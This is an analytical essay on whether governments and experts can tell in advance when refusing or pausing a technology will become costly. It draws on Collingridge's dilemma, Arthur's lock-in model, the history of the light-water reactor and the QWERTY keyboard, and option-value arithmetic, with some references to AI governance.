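# Can institutions tell in advance when a cheap chance to decline a technology is closing?

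## What would it mean to see the chance closing?

Early in the life of a technology, few people earn a living from it and few other systems depend on it, so refusing it disappoints few people besides some inventors and investors. A few decades later, refusing it may mean writing off factories, retraining a workforce and fighting an industry in the courts. Whenever somebody proposes a ban, a delay or a pause, the question comes up of whether a government, a company or an expert body can tell, while refusing is still easy, that it will soon be much harder.

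Declining a technology means refusing, delaying or limiting its development or use, permanently or temporarily. The window for declining is the period when doing so is much easier than it will be later. Entrenchment is the process that closes the window. Declining becomes harder as people invest in the technology, build systems that depend on it, gain an interest in keeping it and spread knowledge of it.

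### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known account of the problem comes from David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology studies who worked on it from the late 1970s to the early 1990s. He argued that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know the harm is coming and can still change the technology. These two conditions are seldom met at the same time. Control is easy at first, but nobody knows enough about the social consequences to justify it. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow," he wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), as quoted in Genus and Stirling's 2018 reassessment of his work, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

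Collingridge's example was the car. In Croy's retelling (*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996), changing the design and use of cars would have been easy in 1908, but nobody then could have predicted the air pollution or the drain on oil reserves. Today the effects are obvious, but hardly anyone can change them. Collingridge called the first situation the prediction horn of the dilemma and the second the control horn. Croy restates the argument in logical form. Control fails either way, because a technology is either at an early stage, when nobody knows what to change, or at a late one, when change is too expensive.

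Policymakers still face much the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed, while acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. Such measures can become as hard to remove as a bad technology.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out, against more fatalistic readings, that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable. His solution was to stop relying on prediction. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he thought error was unavoidable. He held that people choosing among new technologies cannot even list the possible outcomes, let alone assign probabilities to them. He therefore advised them to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, or "corrigible". A decision is corrigible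 if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only modest damage, which they can undo at little expense. Collingridge regarded this rule as equivalent to two others, choosing systems that are easy to control and keeping future options open.

The control cost of a decision is the cost of remedying it if it turns out to be wrong. Where nobody can estimate that cost, Collingridge favoured options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if they fail. He distrusted technologies with long lead times, very large units, heavy capital needs and a dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he traced these features through nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

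Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that in the early days nobody can say how much of it to buy. In 1908 no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes, because no one knew there was anything to monitor. And when time is short, as in the search for an AIDS treatment, a less flexible route may be more reasonable. Croy quotes a partial answer from Collingridge, that one can judge a system's flexibility by looking at the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. Croy replies that this leaves out whether the mistakes will be bad enough to justify the expense. He settles for a weaker rule, that some of the alternatives under development should always be corrigible.

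Croy seems right about the spending decision, but Collingridge's answer is more useful for telling whether the chance to decline a technology is closing. If engineers can read unit size, sunk capital and construction time off the plans, an institution can see that a technology will be hard to give up before it has any idea whether it will want to.

Genus and Stirling complain that researchers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's thought. Responsible innovation has concentrated on the problem of prediction and tried to solve it with earlier and wider consultation. Genus and Stirling argue that the problem of control is also one of power, because late control fails when people lack the means to act, even if they have the facts. Collingridge himself blamed competition between firms or states, and experts whose work serves the organisations that commission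 it. Genus and Stirling would judge an emerging technology by qualities that people can inspect now, such as openness, flexibility and reversibility, rather than by forecasts of its effects.

They also find gaps in his work. He never explains how to decide who counts as an affected party, or how such people would get their way against powerful incumbents. His preference for small steps also seems poorly suited to problems such as climate change that seem to demand fast and broad action. The same difficulty arises here, because learning by trial and error takes time and the chance to decline a technology may close before the first errors come to light.

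### Foreseeing harm and foreseeing cost

Collingridge's dilemma concerns foresight of a technology's harms. To see that the chance to decline is closing, an institution has to foresee how much harder refusing will become. It may have either kind of foresight without the other.

Leaded petrol is an example of the first kind, a forecast of harm. Kovarik reports in *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* that in the 1920s the toxicologist Alice Hamilton and the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that its widespread introduction would be a catastrophic mistake for public health. They could be entirely right about the harm without predicting how hard the additive would later be to remove.

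In the less familiar reverse case, an institution sees the chance closing without claiming to know how severe the risks are. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that the opportunity to set up effective governance of AI "may not remain open indefinitely". The report then says it is uncertain whether the people who expect the most extreme risks are right.

Chemicals offer a close parallel. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, which summarizes a 2001 volume of case studies on ignored hazards, notes that chemists knew from the start that halocarbons and PCBs persist in the environment and disperse readily. Anyone could have deduced that any problem they caused would last for many years. But nobody proposed the mechanism by which halocarbons destroy ozone until 1974. This forecast was about how hard it would be to undo damage, not how hard it would be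 to give up the product, but it shows that people can sometimes tell that harm would be hard to reverse before they can see the harm itself.

It may well be easier to predict how expensive a technology will be to give up than whether anyone will want to give it up, since factories, contracts and users can be counted. But the expense is a weaker reason to act, because nearly every successful technology becomes expensive to give up and nobody wants to decline them all. Losing the option to decline matters to a decision-maker only if there is some real chance of wanting to use it.

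### Terms

The chance to decline a technology usually closes gradually, as declining gets harder. A point of no return, by contrast, is a step after which declining is no longer feasible, such as the release of an organism that spreads by itself. Writers on technology often describe a gradual closing as a point of no return, which makes a difficult reversal sound impossible.

Lead time is the time between an institution's decision to decline a technology and that decision taking effect. If the window for declining closes at time *T* and the lead time is *L*, the institution must decide by *T* − *L*. For example, a government that needs five years to negotiate and ratify a treaty must decide by 2030 if the window closes in 2035. Deciding in 2032 would be too late, even with the window still open, because the treaty wouldn't take effect until 2037.

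A moratorium is an agreed or imposed stop that lasts for a limited time or until some condition holds. Its main attraction is option value, the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more. A trigger is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that obliges someone to decide or act. A conditional commitment is a promise to pause or add safeguards if a stated trigger occurs, and verification means checking that another party is keeping to an agreed limit. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and compute means the chips and computing capacity developers use to train and run AI models.

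### Four degrees of recognition

People often say "they knew" about a past failure. That can mean at least four things, each of which leaves different evidence.

| Degree | What has happened | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An outsider says that the window is closing | A dated article, letter or speech |
| 2 | An official expert body writes it down | A committee report or agency assessment |
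| 3 | The decision-maker accepts it | Minutes, a memo or a public statement that gives the closing as a reason |
| 4 | The decision-maker acts | A law, order, treaty or cancelled programme, with the closing among its grounds |

The European Environment Agency draws a related distinction between societal ignorance, where nobody has the relevant knowledge, and institutional ignorance, where somebody has it but the decision-makers do not. Better communication may cure the institutional ignorance of an institution stuck at the first degree, but it does not help one stuck at the second or third. In the 1960s Britain's Swann Committee anticipated many of the later problems with feeding antimicrobials to farm animals, but researchers did not follow up its concerns about resistance until the 1990s. The committee warned of harm rather than cost, but the example shows how long an official warning can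 remain at the second degree.

The degrees do not always come in order. A minister may accept an outsider's warning that no committee has endorsed. A government may also decline a technology in time for reasons unrelated to the chance closing, such as a budget cut, and that counts as luck. The fourth degree therefore requires some record of why the decision-maker acted.

### Guarding against hindsight

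Once a technology is entrenched, its entrenchment looks obvious, and a long enough search will find someone who predicted it. An institution or outsider should therefore count as having recognised in time that a chance was closing only if they said so, and explained why, in a dated source from before it closed.

The European Environment Agency used dates this way for hazards. Its editors asked the author of each case study when the first credible scientific warning appeared and what regulators then did. The gap between warning and action was typically years or decades, and sometimes more than a century.

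A warning's stated reason matters because "soon it will be too late" can be said of any technology at any time. If the warning names a mechanism, such as cities redesigning their streets around a new vehicle, others can check whether that mechanism was at work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* does moderately well by this standard. It gives the reason that early design choices and security protocols shape later governance as AI systems become interconnected and part of infrastructure. But it names no date or event, so it is hard to imagine what could prove the warning wrong.

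A warning that the chance to decline a technology is closing is a false alarm if the chance stays open or if declining later proves practical. Suppose that a set of cases contains *h* correct warnings, *f* false alarms and *m* closings that nobody foresaw. The share of closings that were foreseen is *h*/(*h* + *m*), and the share of warnings that came true is *h*/(*h* + *f*). Someone who warns every year that every chance is closing will score perfectly on the first measure but poorly on the second. Histories of ignored warnings include correct warnings and sometimes unforeseen closings, but almost never false alarms.

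The most careful attempt to count false alarms looks at warnings of harm. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if the authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence that the risk did not exist. Just four cases qualified: the US response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern leaf corn blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the science was still unsettled.

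Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are few compared with missed warnings, but their figures cannot be applied to closing windows. Of the 88 alleged false alarms they examined, four were confirmed as false. That is not the share of all warnings that were false. Their definition also leaves out alarms on which no regulator acted, such as the supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Those alarms belong in *f* in a count of warnings about windows, because a forecast can be wrong whether or not anyone acts on it.

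If a warning leads to action that preserves the chance to decline, the warning looks like a false alarm afterwards. The best an investigator can do is check whether the mechanism named in the warning was already operating when someone interrupted it.

### Where the cases come from

Many of the cases come from two collections of declined technologies. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, described the larger one in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). It ranges from a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan to the Soviet Union's abandoned early version of the internet, and it includes most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states considered or began. Elsewhere Maas puts the list at about 160 candidate cases, calls it preliminary and says many need much more investigation. He describes his ratings of how strong the restraint was as subjective.

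Some of the candidate cases are deliberate refusals, but others are delays that nobody chose. English investors, for example, avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Motives can be hard to establish too. Maas attributes the decline of the early electric car to cultural taste, but its weak batteries would explain the same facts. He argues that historians are, overall, more likely to overlook refusals than to overcount them, because unbuilt technologies leave few records and they too readily assume that an abandoned project could never have worked.

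The second collection is narrower and better defined. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of downsides that would fall on others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three such cases that the group has investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also has a longer list of plausible cases, including airships and chlorofluorocarbons, that the group has not investigated. The main reservation about the three investigated cases, given in AI Impacts' 2023 summary *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, is that the benefits were huge for society but perhaps not for any one actor. If so, a company would have had little incentive to pursue the technology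 in the first place.

Both collections select cases by their outcome. AI Impacts searches for technologies that somebody held back from, by brainstorming, asking around and looking through related writing, so it finds refusals but misses failed attempts at refusal. The AI Resist List, a newer database introduced in Tech Policy Press' *The World Is Already Resisting AI*, likewise gathers acts of resistance to the AI industry. The European Environment Agency's first volume has the opposite slant, since all its case studies are of warnings that went unheeded. Academic research, like the market, favours the rise of technologies over their fall. *Technologies in Decline*, a volume of studies on how technologies end, criticises this "innovation bias".

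A fair sample would choose technologies without regard to their outcomes. For example, one could take every technology that a national academy reviewed in a given decade and follow each one forward, recording who warned of what and when. None of these collections was assembled that way or designed to record whether anybody saw that the chance to decline was closing. They can show that declining sometimes happens and suggest why, but they cannot provide a success rate.

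## How does declining a technology become expensive?

Besides investment, dependent systems, interests and spreading knowledge, three processes can make a technology hard to refuse. Each user may make it more attractive to the next, rival states may adopt it, and inspectors may lose the ability to check who is abstaining. These processes differ a good deal in who can observe them and how easy they are to reverse.

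### Seven mechanisms

Sunk capital is the plainest way that declining a technology becomes expensive. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis point out in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that a firm will keep running an old plant, even an inferior one, as long as its running costs are below the full cost of a new plant. Suppose that a dirty plant costs 3 per unit of output to build and 6 to run, and a clean one costs 4 to build and 4 to run. Before construction, the clean plant is cheaper, at 8 against 9. Once the dirty plant is built, the 3 is already spent, so running it costs 6 against 8 for a new clean plant. The owner can see this in the accounts, and so can a regulator with the power to demand them. A government can undo it by compensating the owner or by waiting until the dirty plant wears out, when the comparison returns to 8 against 9 and declining is cheap again for a short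 time.

The cost of converting dependent equipment is harder to add up. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* explains that a railway gains more from a track gauge when more of the connecting railways use it. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur counts Britain's narrow gauge among the choices that engineers made for sound reasons and later generations could not easily escape. The engineers of each dependent system know what they would have to rebuild, but usually nobody knows the total, because the track, the wagons and the loading docks belong to different owners. The owners can still convert, but they have to do it at the same time, and there may never be a good year for that because their equipment wears out at different times.

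A technology has increasing returns to adoption when it gets better or more useful as more people adopt it, partly through compatibility with other users and partly through experience. Arthur gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once designs had flown. Many other technologies have decreasing returns. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as it spreads because engineers use up the good dam sites. Manufacturers can see increasing returns in their cost records, and users can say what compatibility is worth to them. Switching later to a neglected alternative means paying for the experience it never gained.

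Organised interests are the easiest to observe, since payrolls, trade associations and much lobbying are public. Over time, more people stand to lose from a refusal, and they become better able to act together. Governments can sometimes buy them out. But the difficulty of refusing may be deliberate. Liebowitz and Margolis mention the economist Oliver Williamson's suggestion that politicians may make redistributive arrangements hard to change in order to bind the parties to a bargain.

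Governments cannot buy back knowledge of a technology. It accumulates in trained people, published methods and working examples. Outsiders can track what is published, but not how much is kept secret. Skills fade when nobody practises them, which slows a revival of the technology but does not prevent it.

Rivalry between states makes a technology harder to decline, even for a country that has built nothing. Each state that adopts it gives the others more reason to fear falling behind, which resembles the way increasing returns make a product more attractive as more customers adopt it. States watch their rivals mainly through intelligence services, which can be wrong, and a mistaken belief that a rival is ahead has the same effect as a correct one. States can reverse the process by agreement if they can check on each other.

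The ability to verify that others are not making a technology can disappear. Inspectors can find and count production plants while the technology needs a few large ones, but they no longer can once production fits into ordinary buildings or the technology becomes easy to copy. New detection methods may restore some of this ability, but inspectors who arrive late must also work out how much the other side has already made, often from its own records. Verification may become impossible while the technology still has few users, so sales figures would not show this.

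### Gradual and sudden closings

The first four mechanisms mostly work gradually. An institution that acts a year late has to overcome another year of factories, habits and lobbying, which may be a lot, but it can still decline the technology. Rivalry usually builds gradually too, though one dramatic success by a rival can speed it up.

Limited knowledge of how to build a technology, and the ability to verify that others have declined it, are more likely to be lost in a single event, such as the publication of a complete design or the first successful test of a weapon. An institution that acts even a day late may have missed its easy chance to decline. It has to start early enough to finish before an event it may not be able to predict, without seeing declining get steadily harder first. Anyone who says that a window is closing should therefore say whether it is closing gradually or suddenly.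 If gradually, they should also say how fast declining is getting harder, and if suddenly, who can cause the event and how soon.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

Arthur's model, published in its standard form in 1989, shows how a gradual process can have a sharp threshold. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time, as their old equipment wears out. Each must choose at once and keep that technology. Half the buyers, type R, naturally prefer A, and the other half, type S, naturally prefer B. Each buyer's payoff is a fixed amount plus something for every earlier buyer of the same technology.

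| Buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | *a*<sub>R</sub> + *r* · *n*<sub>A</sub> | *b*<sub>R</sub> + *r* · *n*<sub>B</sub> |
| Type S | *a*<sub>S</sub> + *s* · *n*<sub>A</sub> | *b*<sub>S</sub> + *s* · *n*<sub>B</sub> |

Here *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of buyers who have already chosen each technology, and *r* and *s* are what each earlier buyer is worth to a newcomer. With increasing returns, *r* and *s* are positive. A type R buyer gives up A when the payoff from B is higher, which happens when

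*n*<sub>B</sub> − *n*<sub>A</sub> > (*a*<sub>R</sub> − *b*<sub>R</sub>) / *r*.

If a type R buyer's natural preference for A is worth 10 and each net adopter of B adds 0.5 to B's value, the buyer is indifferent when B leads by 10/0.5 = 20 adopters. When B leads by 21, its lead is worth 10.5, which outweighs the preference. From then on both types buy B, every sale widens the lead, and A never sells again. Arthur calls this threshold an absorbing barrier. There is a similar barrier on the other side, where A leads by enough that type S buyers give up B.

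Between the barriers, each buyer moves the lead up or down by one, and the two moves are equally likely. Arthur imagines an observer who knows all the payoffs but not the order in which buyers will arrive. This observer can be sure that one technology will take the whole market, but not which one. The observer can, however, calculate how the odds change as the lead grows. If type S buyers are the mirror image of type R and indifferent buyers stay with their favourite, the standard gambler's ruin formula gives B a (*x* + 21)/42 chance of winning when it leads by *x*. That is 50% when the two are level, 74% when B leads by 10 and 98% when it leads by 20. The observer could therefore give a fairly reliable warning well before the lead reaches the barrier.

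An observer who does not know the payoffs is much worse off. Someone who thinks that each adopter adds 0.25 will put the barrier at 40. When B leads by 21, this person believes that nearly half the distance remains, although B has already won. Watching sales will not correct the mistake in time. Until the lead passes the barrier, every type R buyer chooses A and every type S buyer chooses B, whatever the true value of *r*, so the observer learns only that the market has not yet reached the barrier. The first type R buyer to choose B reveals where the barrier is, but only after the lead has passed it. To find it earlier, the observer would have to ask buyers what another user is worth to them, or measure that value in some other way.

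Observers probably get more warning in real markets. Arthur also considers a population in which everyone's preferences differ. The hard barrier then becomes a gradual shift, in which more buyers choose the leading technology over the one they prefer as its lead grows. The first buyers to do this could serve as a warning. Arthur also notes that both technologies may survive if the benefits of adoption level off.

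A government can still pay buyers to choose A after the market has crossed the barrier, which the online exposition *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes as a point of no return. That description holds only for a market left to itself. When B leads by 22, a type R buyer needs a subsidy of just over 1 to choose A. When B leads by 100, a type R buyer needs just over 40 and a type S buyer more than 60. Each further sale of B adds another 0.5 to the subsidy needed. Arthur warns that subsidising a technology that has fallen behind is awkward, because small subsidies achieve nothing and large ones may drive out the leader instead. He advises a government with a clear favourite to intervene at the outset, since events influence the outcome only at certain times.

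Those times can be very early. Arthur thinks petrol cars gained their decisive edge over steam cars in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better and larger manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to them. Collingridge put the easy time for changing the car in 1908. If Arthur is right, one of the important choices about cars had been made ten years earlier.

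The model needs some adapting to describe a refusal, because its buyers must choose A or B and cannot wait or go without. B therefore has to stand for an older or safer way of doing the same job. The model also has no technology owners, so nobody in it has a reason to promote a technology.

### The light-water reactor

The economist Robin Cowan applied this way of thinking to nuclear power in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990). Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Their main rivals in the 1950s either cooled the fuel with gas or slowed the neutrons with heavy water, which contains a heavier type of hydrogen.

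In Cowan's account, light water was chosen mainly because the United States Navy had developed it for submarines. The first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, first sailed under nuclear power in 1955. The same naval programme produced the reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which began supplying electricity in 1957. By the time a civilian market emerged in the 1960s, light water had a long head start in experience, which American manufacturers extended by offering complete plants at fixed prices. Other designs were ready to compete only after light water had become entrenched. France, which had developed its own gas-cooled reactors, switched to light water in 1969.

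This mostly fits Arthur's model. An early advantage that had little to do with generating electricity grew with experience until buyers had good reason to follow one another. The details fit less well, because the Navy's decision was hardly a small event and governments were not anonymous buyers choosing one after another. Arthur expected most methods of generating power to share the market, since each becomes more expensive as it spreads. That may be true of coal, dams and reactors as a group, but it was much less true of reactor designs, because their builders all learned from one another's plants.

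Contemporaries do not seem to have foreseen the result, at least at first. In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed poised to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. Britain had opened its gas-cooled station at Calder Hall in 1956. But much of the experience that mattered was being gained in submarines, so civilian power stations were the wrong measure of which design was ahead. American naval engineers and manufacturers were better placed to notice this, but they had no obvious reason to regard their own lead as a problem.

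Later buyers behaved as the theory predicts. The *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* records that American utility executives considering future reactor orders asked for safer and simpler designs and accepted that these would cost more to build. Yet they rejected any radical departure from proven technology and strongly favoured staying with light water. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* attributes the dominance of light water to American nuclear politics, industrial interests and accumulated know-how, and adds that even severe accidents did not lead engineers to develop a safer type. At least three of the seven mechanisms were therefore at work together, so it is difficult to say how much increasing returns contributed.

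It is less certain that the world ended up with an inferior reactor, because nobody knows how good a gas-cooled reactor would be after the same investment. Liebowitz and Margolis raise this objection to the claim that electric cars might have far better batteries today if manufacturers had kept building them since 1900. They point out that no one can prove or refute such a claim.

A technology can become entrenched over its closest rivals and still be fairly easy to do without. Utilities that wanted a reactor found it hard to avoid light-water designs, but several countries have held back from nuclear power altogether.

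### The dispute over lock-in

Economists have debated these ideas mostly through the example of the typewriter. In 1873 Christopher Sholes arranged the keys of his machine so that the type bars would jam less often, and the top row began with the letters QWERTY. Remington made about a thousand of the machines. Employers bought them, typists learned the layout, teachers taught it, and other manufacturers copied it.

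The economic historian Paul David made the story famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). He argued that typing skills and machines depended on each other, that a common standard brought economies of scale, and that people could not easily recover their investment in training. He concluded that these conditions led the industry to standardise too early on the wrong system. The better system was supposedly August Dvorak's keyboard, introduced in 1932. David repeated a claim that typists who switched to it would recover the cost of retraining within ten days of starting.

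The evidence for Dvorak's keyboard is mixed. A US Navy test, in which Dvorak himself was the efficiency expert, reportedly raised production by 74% (Library of Congress, 2023). But in 1956 the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the US government, ran its own trial and within months decided to stay with QWERTY. That decision is rather damaging to David's story, because a very large employer that could have retrained its own typists turned the alternative down. Liebowitz and Margolis reviewed the history in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Three ergonomic studies they cite put Dvorak's speed advantage at 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%.

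Liebowitz and Margolis object more broadly that economists use "path dependence", the influence of past choices on present ones, for three different things. In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second, people come to regret a choice, but nobody could have known better when they made it. In the third, people failed to take a better, feasible option that someone knew or could have known about. The first two are common. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the third is rare, because anyone who can see a better path has a chance to profit from it. For instance, the owner of a promising building site can offer cheap leases to the first firms and recover the money from later ones.

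Liebowitz and Margolis apply the same argument to a numerical example of Arthur's. The first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, although B becomes the better choice once more than thirty people use it. Arthur concludes that everyone will choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that choosing B is a stable outcome if later adopters also benefit earlier ones, and everyone knows the payoffs and expects a large market. Buyers get stuck with A only if they know little beyond their own immediate payoff and somebody else knows that B is better but cannot make money from it.

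In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) considers this circular. He thinks his critics assume that markets correct their failures and then infer that no failure can have lasted. What is profitable for one firm in the situation it has inherited may differ from what would have been best for everybody. He also argues that the burden of proof belongs to those who think the market picked the best option, because economic theory gives no assurance that it will when returns increase with adoption. They should count the cost of all the repairs and workarounds along the way, rather than just compare today's keyboards. He regards QWERTY as a minor illustration that has had too much attention, and names light-water reactors as another case.

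Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger case on QWERTY itself, since David's reply offers no new evidence that typists lost much. His logical point is sound, but it shows only that serious mistakes are possible.

This dispute matters less here than its tone suggests, because both sides accept that early choices have lasting effects and can be costly to change, and a closing window requires nothing more. They disagree about whether people get stuck with mistakes that somebody could see and fix. Liebowitz and Margolis expect such cases to be rare because people who know of a better option can profit from it. That is plausible when the people who would gain from a change are customers, but much less so when the harm falls on bystanders. The children who breathed lead from petrol could not pay the oil companies to stop adding it. Liebowitz and Margolis also limit their finding to private markets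 and concede, in a later encyclopedia entry, that "in nonmarket contexts less is known" (Margolis and Liebowitz (1998)). The finding therefore largely excludes reactors, which governments developed and promoted.

Their best case, the contest between the Betamax and VHS home video formats, also shows that a choice can look closed while it is still open. Sony launched Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. Its first tapes lasted an hour. VHS used a larger cassette that could hold more tape, and in the summer of 1977 the American company RCA began selling a VHS machine that could record for four hours. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States, by the middle of 1979 it was outselling it by more than two to one, and by 1983 Betamax had 12% of the world market. An observer judging by market share in early 1977 would have seen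 a dominant firm, a growing number of users and a strong incentive to own the same machine as one's friends, and might well have declared the choice closed.

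## When is it worth declining before the facts are in?

An observer who wrongly declared the video market closed in early 1977 would have lost very little. A government that gives up a useful technology through a similar mistake loses its benefits. If it waits too long to reject a harmful technology, it may pay several times as much to get rid of it. Economists studying wild land worked out how to weigh these mistakes against each other in the 1970s.

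### Option value

The economists Arrow and Fisher argued in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that undeveloped land has a value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis misses. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model in its simplest form. In each of two periods, a planner chooses whether to preserve a tract of land or develop it. Development is permanent. How much the land will be worth in the second period is unknown until that period begins.

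Suppose developing land at once brings in 10 in the first period and 50 in the second. Leaving it wild brings in nothing in the first period and either 80 or 10, with equal probability, in the second. The average of 80 and 10 is 45, which is less than 50, so a planner who looks only at averages expects to develop the land in the second period even after waiting. That planner values developing now at 60 and waiting at 50.

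But a planner who waits can choose after learning what the wild land is worth. If it is worth 80, the planner keeps it. If it is worth 10, the planner develops it and gets 50. Waiting is worth 65 on average, so the planner should wait.

The option value is the difference between 65 and 50, or 15. If *W* is the second-period value of the land left wild and *D* its value developed, then

option value = E[max(*W*, *D*)] − max(E[*W*], E[*D*]),

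where E means the average over everything that might happen. It is never negative, because choosing after learning is at least as good as choosing beforehand. Fisher points out that it does not depend on any dislike of risk. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect.

The OECD lists three conditions that must all hold: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. Without the last, a planner gains nothing by waiting. Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption fits land better than it fits many technologies, whose harms may come to light only when people use them. Economic models of AI adoption lead to different advice partly because they make different assumptions about learning.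 *Regulating Transformative Technologies* assumes that society learns over time and favours gradual adoption, while Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that regulators learn from use and often favours faster adoption.

### A worked example

With land, it is obvious which choice is permanent. With a technology, it depends on whether the window has closed.

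Suppose declining a technology now costs 10. The technology has a 0.2 probability of proving harmful, in which case keeping it causes 100 in damage. If the institution waits, it learns whether the technology is harmful. It can then decline for 10 if the window is still open, or for 80 if the window has closed, which happens with probability *q*.

| What the institution finds after waiting | Probability | Cost |
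|---|---|---|
| The technology is harmless | 0.8 | 0 |
| It is harmful and the window is open | 0.2 × (1 − *q*) | 10 |
| It is harmful and the window has closed | 0.2 × *q* | 80 |

The expected cost of waiting is 2 + 14*q*. Declining now costs 10, so it is better only if *q* is above 4/7, or about 57%. Below that threshold, the technology is worth keeping for now, even if it may well become eight times as expensive to give up, because there is a four-in-five chance that nobody will want to give it up. If the window ends in a point of no return, an institution that later wants to give the technology up suffers the full damage of 100 instead of paying 80. The expected cost of waiting is then 2 + 18*q*, and the threshold falls to 4/9, or about 44%.

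Nearly all the appeal of waiting comes from learning. Suppose the institution would know no more later than it does now. It would still decline for 10 if the window was open, because the expected damage is 20, and it would bear that expected damage if the window had closed. Waiting would cost 10 + 10*q* on average, which is never less than the 10 it costs to decline at once.

A moratorium can be better than either course if research continues while it lasts. If it costs *m* and keeps the window open until the institution knows whether the technology is harmful, the total expected cost is *m* + 2. When *q* is 0.5, waiting without a moratorium costs 9, so the moratorium is worthwhile if *m* is below 7. But if people can learn about the harm only by using the technology, the institution incurs the cost of the moratorium and learns nothing about the harm.

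Waiting is also worth less to an institution that will not use what it learns. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, repeats an older caution that a delay counts as an option only if it comes with a credible right and a meaningful later decision. A government that would never give up an established technology, whatever the evidence, faces an expected loss of 20 from waiting. If it is ever going to decline, it should do so now, even if its experts are sure the window will stay open.

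### What a warning is worth

At *q* = 0.5, waiting has an expected cost of 9 and declining costs 10, so an institution with no other information should wait. Now suppose a forecaster can tell it for certain whether the window will close. Half the time the forecaster says it will, and the institution declines at a cost of 10 instead of waiting at an expected cost of 16. The other half of the time, the institution waits at an expected cost of 2. The average cost falls from 9 to 6, so the perfect warning is worth 3.

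A forecaster who is right 70% of the time, both when the window will close and when it will stay open, saves much less. A forecast of closing raises *q* to 0.7. Waiting would then cost 11.8, so the institution declines for 10. A forecast of staying open lowers *q* to 0.3, so the institution waits at a cost of 6.2. The average cost is 8.1, a saving of 0.9. For a forecaster who is right a fraction *a* of the time, the saving is 7*a* − 4. It reaches zero at about 57% accuracy, because below that the institution should wait whatever the forecast. The 70% is illustrative, not a measured success rate.

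The same forecaster is no help where windows rarely close. If *q* starts at 0.1, a forecast of closing raises it only to about 0.21, and the institution should keep waiting. The forecaster would have to be right more than 92% of the time for its forecast to justify declining now. So some of the officials who ignored warnings that later came true may have acted sensibly given what they knew.

With these numbers, a false alarm is worse than a missed closing. An institution that declines when the window would have stayed open loses 10 instead of 2, so the false alarm adds 8 to its losses. One that waits when the window is about to close loses 16 instead of 10, so the missed closing adds 6. If the closing is a point of no return, missing it adds 10 and becomes the worse mistake.

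Knowing early whether the technology is harmful would help more than knowing whether the window will close. It would cut the expected cost by 7, from 9 to 2, while knowing about the window would cut it by 3. Collingridge would answer that harm usually can't be known early, so forecasting whether the window will close is more practical.

### Restraint can be irreversible too

The example understates the losses from declining early, because it counts 10 for declining and nothing for the benefits lost afterwards. A patient who dies during a delay gets no benefit from a treatment approved later. Engineers move to other work and lose their skills. A rival may build the kind of self-reinforcing lead described in Arthur's model. Suppose that such losses add another 10 whenever an institution declines a technology that would have proved harmless. The average loss from declining now is then 18. The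 average loss from waiting is at most 16, so the institution should wait even if the window is certain to close.

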